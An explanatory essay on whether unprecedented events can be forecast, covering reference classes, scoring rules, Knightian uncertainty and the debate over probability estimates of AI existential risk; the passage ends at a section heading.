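# Can unprecedented events be forecast? Reference classes, novelty and the case of AI

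## Reference classes, base rates and four senses of "never happened before"

Forecasting means stating how likely an event is before anyone knows whether it will happen. Insurers, weather services and intelligence analysts usually start by asking how often similar events have happened before. An insurer, for example, prices a policy for a 40-year-old driver from the accident records of other 40-year-old drivers. But some of the events people most want to forecast, such as a war fought with nuclear weapons on both sides or the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task, have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Some writers conclude that nobody can put a meaningful probability on such an event. Others think it can still be done using looser comparisons, an understanding of how the thing works, measured trends, or formal rules for reasoning with very little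 data. The dispute depends on a few simple ideas from statistics and philosophy that are easily confused.

### The textbook that took eight years

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman supplied the best-known illustration of forecasting from past cases. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. It included experienced teachers, some of his students, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand in a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

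Kahneman next asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox, who had shared the group's optimism a moment earlier, recalled that about 40 percent of such teams had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. When asked how this team compared, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the book.

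The other teams were a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the one being forecast that their outcomes are evidence about it. The 40 percent was a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome within a reference class. Forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases is called taking the *outside view*. The team's first guesses came from the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details and workings of the case itself. The members projected forward from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken.

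Kahneman gives two reasons why the projection failed. First, the early chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team wrote them when its commitment was at its peak. Second, divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies delayed the work. No member could have listed these in advance, and each was unlikely, but a long project can go wrong in so many ways that some of them will probably happen. The other teams had also had divorces and illnesses, so Fox's figures already included the resulting delays. The main attraction of the outside view is that it accounts for such problems without anyone having to name them.

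Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point. It is the prediction to make when you know nothing about a case except its category, and he then adjusts it for the details of the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the city's average for women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you raise your guess. Fox's "below average" was an adjustment of this kind.

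The story is weak evidence because it concerns one project and the statistics were one man's recollections. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes an older telling that gives an even chance of failure instead of 40 percent. Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke. He claims only that, with a well-chosen reference class, the outside view will indicate roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside view isn't even close.

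### One case, many classes

Much depends on choosing the class well. In a 2023 interview that the blog Conversable Economist excerpted, Kahneman said that the class had been pretty obvious for the textbook but often isn't. For example, a forecast for the next film by a director who has already made several could be based on his earlier films or on other people's films in the same genre.

The *reference class problem* is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not determine which to use. The English logician John Venn observed in 1866 that any individual thing has an indefinite number of attributes, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In the 20th century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

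After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he gave three estimates of how often a solid-fuel booster rocket would fail.

| Reference class | Failures per rocket | Failures per shuttle flight (two boosters) |
|---|---|---|
| All previous flights in the record | 1 in 25 | about 1 in 12 |
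| Mature rockets only | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| Rockets with specially selected and inspected parts | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 50 |

Only the top row is based on a count, of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. That count includes the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding the mistakes, so Feynman thought the second row more reasonable. The third row is his judgment of what special care might achieve, and he doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000. All three classes are sensible, but the highest rate is at least four times the lowest.

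NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Officials rejected the record of earlier rockets as a reference class because those rockets were unmanned and the shuttle carried people. Yet they also cited the historical success of crewed flight, which is itself a reference class, and a more flattering one. The shuttle went on to fly 135 missions using 270 boosters, of which one failed, Challenger's. One failure is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but it fits Feynman's view that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 far better than it fits management's number.

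Feynman's classes are nested, so Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with enough records gives some guidance. It gives less when classes only overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a version of an old puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. Ten of the attendees were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99 percent based on all attendees, 10 percent based on Scouts, and 33 percent based on Canadians.

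Reichenbach thought that such a conflict has no formal solution and can be resolved only by learning more about the cases where the classes overlap. The rodeo figures happen to show how well this can work. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody is in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Since he paid, the right answer is 0 percent. The Scout figure was close to that, while the figure for all attendees was almost as far off as possible.

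Most real problems are harder. Kahneman, crediting the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, advised looking at several reference classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is also easier to manage for anyone making many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted, and the models often disagree. The hospital can check what happened to the patients they disagreed on and correct at least one of the models. Forecasters of unprecedented events usually can't do this, because they face a single event and have no such group to check.

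### Unique under one description, ordinary under another

Taken literally, "having no reference class" doesn't distinguish unprecedented events from any others. Every event resembles past events in some ways and differs from them in others, so either all events have a reference class or none do, depending on how close a match we require.

Roth and Tolbert give the example of a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer compares Alice only with people identical to her in every respect, the reference class is empty. The same is true of next Tuesday's weather, or any marriage or war, because every event is unprecedented if described in enough detail.

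The opposite holds when the description is looser. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Interpretations of Probability*, the philosopher Alan Hájek notes that he belongs to a class consisting of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but nobody would conclude from this that Hájek has a 50 percent chance of being under seven feet tall.

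Whether past cases help forecast a new one depends on whether the differences between them affect the outcome. Showing that the event is unique, or that it belongs to some class, doesn't settle this. For example, carrying people doesn't by itself change a booster's rubber seals, though it might make the booster safer if it led engineers to inspect the parts more carefully. To judge whether a difference matters, a forecaster has to know something about causes, which a table of frequencies doesn't provide. People who disagree about whether AI belongs with electricity, with earlier software or with nothing are mostly disagreeing about which differences matter.

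### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Whether a first-of-its-kind event can have a probability at all depends partly on what "probability" means, and there are two main candidates.

On the frequency view, a probability is the number of times an outcome occurred divided by the number of times it could have occurred. This requires repeated cases. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probabilities over endless sequences of trials, accepted that single cases have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and by that standard no candidate had a probability of winning the 2020 US presidential election.

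"Never happened" is different from "never tried". If a rocket has flown fifty times without exploding, the observed frequency of explosions is zero out of fifty. That is informative, and statisticians have rules for turning a count of zero into a usable estimate. If the rocket has never flown, there is no frequency to use.

On the other view, a probability is a person's degree of belief that something will happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if some event happens and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 20 cents, your probability for the event is 0.2. This definition works even for events that have never happened before or can't be repeated, as long as it is clear what would count as the event happening, so that someone can eventually settle the bet.

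Degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other. Suppose you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if candidate A wins an election for 30 cents, the same ticket on candidate B for 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if either of them wins for 50 cents. I could sell you the two single tickets for 60 cents, buy the combined one from you for 50, and keep 10 cents whoever won. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and a person whose beliefs obey the rules of probability is immune to it. But beliefs can obey those rules and still be absurd.

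Most people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief therefore want them to depend on evidence as well, and past frequencies are some of the best evidence, so they still face the reference class problem. In his 2007 paper *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argued that any account of probability informative enough to guide people's expectations faces a version of the problem, not just the frequency view. He proposed treating every probability as conditional on some description of the case. Each of Alfred's three numbers is then correct given its own description, and none of them has to be the real one. Hájek conceded that this doesn't settle which description to rely on when placing a bet.

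### How to grade a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, that one case isn't enough to show whether the forecast was bad. But a long run of forecasts can be judged, even if every event in it was a one-off, with a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades probabilities against outcomes.

The oldest in common use comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to end a long-running argument among meteorologists about what makes a weather forecast good. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". Say a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower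 is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some versions add up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.)

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks rain is 80 percent likely, her expected score from saying so is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100 percent would worsen it to 0.20, and so would hedging down to 60 percent. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* when honest forecasts get the best expected score.

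The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. The same 80 percent forecast scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if it rains and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if it doesn't. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its counterpart Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

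The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters a good deal for events without precedent. Suppose two people forecast something that has never happened, one giving it a probability of 1 percent and the other 0.1 percent, and then it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are far apart, at −4.61 and −6.91. A third person, who gave it a probability of zero because it had never happened before, gets the worst possible Brier score of 1, only slightly worse than the others. Their logarithmic score is minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset, however good they are.

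### Four ways of being new

People say "this has never happened before" about at least four different situations, which give a forecaster very different amounts of information. Each is named below.

The mildest sense is a *new case*, another member of a familiar series. A rocket's first flight is unprecedented for that rocket, but many other rockets have had first flights. The Space Review counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital launch attempts of different rocket families. The Falcon 1 prompted the count. Some people had praised it for being different from other rockets, yet expected it to fail on its debut as others had. They also overestimated the base rate of failure, since slightly more than half of the debuts succeeded. An AI example is whether a company's next model will beat its previous one on a standard test, since the company has released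 models before.

A *new level* occurs when a measured quantity goes beyond its observed range. An example in AI would be a training run with ten times the computing power of any before it. The classic example outside AI comes from the philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, which describes an Indian prince who had always lived in a warm climate and refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", although he was wrong.

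Hume notes in a footnote that although the prince had only ever seen liquid water, he had never seen water in the cold, so he had no experience of it failing to freeze there. The inhabitants of Sumatra, Hume adds, never saw water in Muscovy in winter, so they can't be positive about what would happen to it there. They could guess by analogy, but the analogy would mislead them, because water stays liquid with each degree of cooling until it reaches the freezing point and hardens at once. The prince would have found no sign of this change however many measurements he took in his own climate.

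*The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* reports that early critics of Hume objected that, on his theory, nobody could ever infer a new fact. That objection is fair against anyone who lets past experience decide everything, but less fair against Hume, who thought that strong enough testimony should have convinced the prince. He distinguished between reports that go *against* experience and reports that merely don't conform to it, and put frost in the second group. In modern terms, the prince could reasonably have given ice a low probability, but not zero. Above all, he lacked any idea of why water is liquid.

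A *new kind* is a new type of thing that has no record at all but whose workings people can model. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster who has written about unprecedented events for Metaculus, gives the example of the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, the bomb's designers worried that the fireball might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They had no record of what happens to air at such temperatures, so they worked from the physics and concluded that the reaction would radiate away most of its energy and die out. They were right, though they admitted that some other form of burning remained possible. De Neufville's AI example is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks comparing it with earlier technologies is still instructive, and better than making no comparison, but that any realistic forecast should be highly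 uncertain.

The last sense is an *undescribed outcome*, one that nobody has specified or can model. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a new design of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 reacted too. The yield was two and a half times what they expected, and the fallout exposed people in the Marshall Islands to high levels of radiation. The lithium-7 reaction wasn't on the designers' list of possible outcomes, so they had given it no probability at all, not even a low one.

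An outcome that nobody has described in detail can still fall under a broader description that somebody could have written down. A physicist in 1954 could have used the record of earlier miscalculations to estimate the probability that "the yield will be at least double the calculated figure", much as Fox's figures covered divorces that nobody foresaw. Similarly, a forecaster can put a number on "an AI system will cause more than a thousand deaths by 2035" without knowing how it would happen. But forecasters can't put a number on a specific mechanism that nobody has yet imagined, so there would be no forecast of that mechanism to score.

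## The case that some novel events have no usable probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight divided probabilities into three types. Some come from calculation, like the chance of rolling a six. Some come from counting past cases, like the chance that a house of a given type burns down. He called the rest estimates, and his example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does some sums but relies mostly on judgment, and there aren't enough similar decisions to show how often such judgments turn out right. Knight used "risk" for the first two types and "uncertainty" for situations like the manufacturer's, which are too unusual to group with others.

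An insurer who knows how many houses burn each year can treat the losses as a fixed cost and charge for them. Nobody can do that for the manufacturer's losses, and Knight thought this was why profits exist.

Knight also qualified the distinction heavily. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough resemblance. One could count how many past factory extensions succeeded, though he doubted that anyone would act on such a count. Another option is to group one person's past judgments on all sorts of matters, which forecasters now call a track record. He thought that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated case. He added that people rarely see a case as isolated, because similar ones will come up again, except when their whole fortune or life is at stake. A decision that risks human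 extinction fits that exception, so Knight's distinction doesn't by itself justify treating a chance of extinction differently because nobody can measure it.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, or how soon a new invention will become obsolete. People still have to act, so they behave as though they had weighed every outcome by its probability, and Keynes accused classical economics of ignoring how little basis those probabilities have. Milton Friedman later rejected Knight's distinction. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, he wrote that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to everything conceivable.

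Keynes could have accepted that as a description of how people behave, but he objected that the numbers had no evidence behind them. Similarly, most participants in the argument over AI agree that a person can name a number for an unprecedented event, but they disagree about whether anyone else should rely on it.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

Knight's manufacturer could at least say what might happen. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King discuss situations where people can't do even that, because they can't conceive of all the relevant events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems.

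Proponents of this view start from the mathematics of probability. To use probabilities, an analyst needs a set of outcomes that don't overlap and that together cover everything, and then divides a total of 1 among them. This is impossible if nobody can describe the outcomes. Proponents contrast AI with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. With AI, the regulator lacks both the list of harms and their frequencies. Past harms are a poor substitute for the list, because people tend to assume that the worst harm on record is the worst possible.

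This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know the full range of losses that AI might cause, which an insurer would want to know. It is weaker against a forecast for a single yes-or-no question. Either AI causes human extinction by 2100 or it doesn't, and those two outcomes cover every possibility, including the ones nobody has imagined, so a forecaster can divide the total probability between them.

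The gaps in the list still make the forecast less reliable, and they can make it too low or too high. Forecasters who add up the probabilities of the catastrophes they can think of will underestimate the risk if they miss some. They will overestimate it if they instead list the ways humanity might survive, multiply together the chances that each one fails, and miss some of those.

Carpenter and colleagues still recommend trying to estimate such risks. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose that an agency write a detailed scenario, that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost, and that the agency then publish the results and start on another. Each scenario moves a catastrophe from the unknown group to the imagined one.

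Their model is the US terrorism insurance program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that used 100 pounds of TNT to scatter radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. No such attack has ever happened. But the program asked about the damage, not how likely the attack was, so it's a precedent for only the easier half of the proposal.

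### No class, no theory, no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the more limited claim that governments shouldn't act on anyone's estimate of existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

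Past cases work best as a guide to an event when their causes closely resemble the causes of that event. Coin tosses fit this condition best. Car accidents fit it less well, since an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses, but that is still good enough to set a price. Political events are harder. No country had left the euro as of 2015, when people were asking whether Greece would, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

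Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much harder to forecast than even these events. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. This is better than simply calling the event unique, because they identify the differences that would affect the outcome.

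Narayanan and Kapoor take their example of a theory from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes says his chance of catching a suspect that night is exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing left to chance is which bust contains it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that physics allows something similar for asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. The assumptions also don't cover whether people would keep control of the system.

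That leaves judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is how widely the estimates vary. In a 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile AI expert's estimate of the probability of extinction and the 25th-percentile superforecaster's differed by a factor of at least 100. (Superforecasters are people with a top record in forecasting tournaments.) In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why such estimates differ. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent.

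Agreement among forecasters wouldn't show much either. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating such a probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model with four uncertain inputs and gets a total of about 20 percent when all four are set to 50 percent. It gets about the same total by assuming that transformative AI is inevitable and probably uncontrollable, but most likely well-meaning. Forecasters who agree on the total could therefore hold very different beliefs.

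People often trust forecasters who can't explain their reasoning if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works here. They give the example of someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't persuade anybody, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens. Forecasts about 2100 also can't be checked for decades, and a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction wouldn't survive to get credit for it.

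The tournament's organizers tried to get around the delay with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for human extinction from AI, since there is little evidence to work with and future participants could start from the published median.

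The last step in the argument is political. A government that wants to restrict what people may do owes them an explanation, unlike a tipster at the Kentucky Derby. The authors hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricted the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and users who would lose from it would be entitled to ask where the probability came from, and "an expert felt it was about 10 percent" is a poor answer. The argument depends heavily on this step, because a weak estimate can still be the best one available to a person making a private decision.

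They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no event has one clearly correct reference class. They also largely agree that unique events can have probabilities in principle. They call their objection to AI extinction forecasts empirical, so better evidence could in theory overturn it. They don't mind scholars or companies making such forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters can usefully predict AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. They worry about how people define milestones. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed with the number. But the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought governments could learn very little from that.

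### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that, in practice, a track record can't show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never reports less than 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95 percent chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

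To see where the numbers come from, write ε for G's minimum, here 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below ε. On such a question, F's expected lead under the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

F's lead averages about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question, over all questions, including the 99 percent on which it has no lead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at roughly 0.1, so luck shifts the average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). That shift has to be much smaller than ε²/4 for F's lead to stand out, so N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, F's average lead is only ε³/3, so N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

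The arithmetic is sound as a rough estimate, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions, in which case F might fall behind just by getting more surprising ones. Forecasting tournaments usually put the same questions to everyone, which removes most of the luck. If F and G both say 60 percent, they get the same score whatever happens, so the question adds no noise to the comparison.

On shared questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is only about ε²/4 per question, which happens to equal F's average lead. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when the total lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation:

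N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

Solving for N gives about 10.8/ε², or roughly 108,000 questions. F and G tie on all of them except the 1 percent with true probabilities below 1 percent, so an evaluator could use only those, about 10.8/ε ≈ 1,080 questions. The evaluator could pick them out without knowing the true probabilities, because they are the questions on which G answered exactly 1 percent.

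The Brier score improves even more, because its trillion also came mostly from luck that cancels out on shared questions.

| Questions used | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions for both | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

A simple count makes the smallest numbers plausible. If G says 1 percent on 1,100 questions, G expects about 11 of the events to happen. The true probabilities average half a percent, so only five or six will. (With so few events the usual bell-curve approximation is slightly too generous to F, and the exact requirement is somewhat higher.)

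A large forecasting platform could manage a thousand questions, but choosing them is difficult. Someone could be accurate on a thousand questions about unlikely bank failures, coups and earthquakes and might still exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI, because they know less about it or because their friends all worry about it. To test for that, an evaluator would need about a thousand unlikely events that resemble AI extinction, and people disagree about whether even one exists. This is the reference class problem applied to the forecaster's record, so the calculation doesn't give a separate reason to think that exaggeration is undetectable. The point about the election expert and the aliens is still a good one.

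Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that scoring rules push forecasters toward high numbers. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily if the event happens, a forecaster with a wide range in mind would do well to report the upper end. But as they note, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the range. If someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 9.9 percent, their best answer is 5 percent, which is also the right probability for them to bet on. Reporting 9.9 percent would worsen their expected score.

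People may still inflate small probabilities for other reasons. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes a widespread intuition that if something bad has happened before, something far worse must have at least a 1 to 5 percent chance. G applies this kind of minimum out of habit.

### What a number adds to "unlikely"

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, points out in her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers will disagree about how small a negligible risk is. Hickman would rather have a number, even for an event with no clear reference class.

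Hickman's best evidence is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 a *Foreign Policy* article said that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and in late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It's hard to know what to do with phrases like these. Meanwhile the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Readers could see from the numbers how fast opinion was moving, and in which direction. But Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, so the invasion was a new case of a familiar kind of event, and forecasting it well doesn't show that forecasters can handle a new kind.

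She also argues that numbers show how people would change their minds. In her example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 percent. The first sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second an 80 percent chance. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of existential risk rises to one in a thousand, while the second person's rises only to 10.2 percent, because they were expecting something like it.

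The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already makes one in 100,000, ten times the total they started with. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have noticed it if the same person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months before the exchange, in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050, although only Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Percentages can express that difference. He also argues that if Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment, an oil trader who acts on that number will do better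 over time than one who picks a number at random. Alexander thinks it would be perverse to accept this and still deny that 17 percent is the chance of impeachment.

Critics often reply that giving a precise number suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander disagrees, because a probability describes only the balance between the outcomes. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased when you don't know which way, even though you know much more about the fair coin. People who want to know how much evidence lies behind a probability can ask.

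He is right about the number, but governments do need to ask. Ten heads in a row should barely change your forecast for a coin you know to be fair, but should push it well above 50 percent for the biased coin. A probability based on little evidence may also change a lot by next year, which is a reason to prefer policies that are easy to reverse. One way to convey this is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests replacing, say, a 40 percent chance that a model produces false information with "between 25 and 50 percent", and explains that this means at least as likely as two heads in a row and at most as likely as heads on a single flip.

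On AI specifically, Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing at all about whether it could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Most people find that absurd, and he thinks this shows that they do know something. Most technologies haven't destroyed the world, for a start, which favors a low number. But AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so the number shouldn't be as low as a simple count of past technologies would suggest. (Complete ignorance gives 50 percent only if you divide the future into two possibilities. With three you would get 33 percent.)

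Alexander shows that a person can reasonably estimate a probability and that stating it is clearer than hinting at it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this and cite his defense approvingly. They ask whether a government may restrict people's freedom on the basis of such an estimate, and neither the Pluto example nor Samotsvety's record of political forecasts settles that.

### Who has to prove what

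A reader challenged the essay more directly in the comments. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought that policies should also help if the risk is high.

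Another commenter reversed their alien example. Suppose a very reliable source told us that aliens would arrive in 20 years, and we knew nothing else about them. We would have no reference class for this and hardly any theory, yet few people would conclude that there was nothing to prepare for.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this objection. They describe several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For example, people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote they admit that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave out the reasons. They argue that advocates who use high estimates to call for restrictions on freedom have to justify their numbers. If people used low estimates to argue for restrictions, those estimates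 would need the same scrutiny.

This is a reasonable rule for making decisions, and courts follow a similar one when they require the prosecution to prove its case. But just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent, a failure to prove that AI is dangerous doesn't show that the risk is small. The rule also can't justify listing biases in only one direction if the aim is to find out whether the estimates are too high. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a simple reason they might be too low, which is that Metaculus forecasters can safely predict that humanity will survive, since their points won't matter if everybody dies.

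How much the burden of proof matters depends on the cost of the policy. By the estimate of the concerned group that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, a policy that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. By the skeptics' estimate, it would lower it by 0.012 points. If the policy is cheap enough to be worth adopting for a reduction of 0.01 points, both groups should support it, and it doesn't matter who is right. If it's worth adopting only for a reduction of at least 0.1 points, the concerned group should support it and the skeptics should oppose it, so a government needs a rule about who has to prove what.

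According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a regulator unsure how likely a harm is can use the highest plausible probability, to be cautious, or the lowest, to avoid unnecessary rules. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions amounts to using the lowest.

Governments sometimes restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it is harmful. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe before they may sell it, even though this restricts their freedom and delays treatments that patients want. The usual reason is that a dangerous drug would harm people who couldn't judge it for themselves. A similar reason applies to AI if the risk is real, because extinction would kill people who never agreed to take the chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state shouldn't act on beliefs that reasonable people can reject therefore doesn't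 count only against intervention. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is too small to bother with, and a government that leaves AI alone is relying on a belief like that, or on the belief that intervening would do more harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk needs its own evidence. They can defend it without knowing the size of the risk, just as a doctor can know that smoking raises a patient's risk of a heart attack without knowing how large that risk is. But they need to explain how restrictions would increase the risk, and they left that for a later essay.

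## The case that a new technology still belongs to a class

Narayanan and Kapoor say that no past event resembles extinction from AI closely enough to help anyone forecast it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects run over budget, has heard managers make a similar claim about installing warehouse software. He and his colleagues think that people regularly overestimate how unusual their own case is and make worse forecasts as a result. If they are right, we should be suspicious whenever someone claims that a case has no reference class, including when the case is AI.

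### Fifty-nine unique projects

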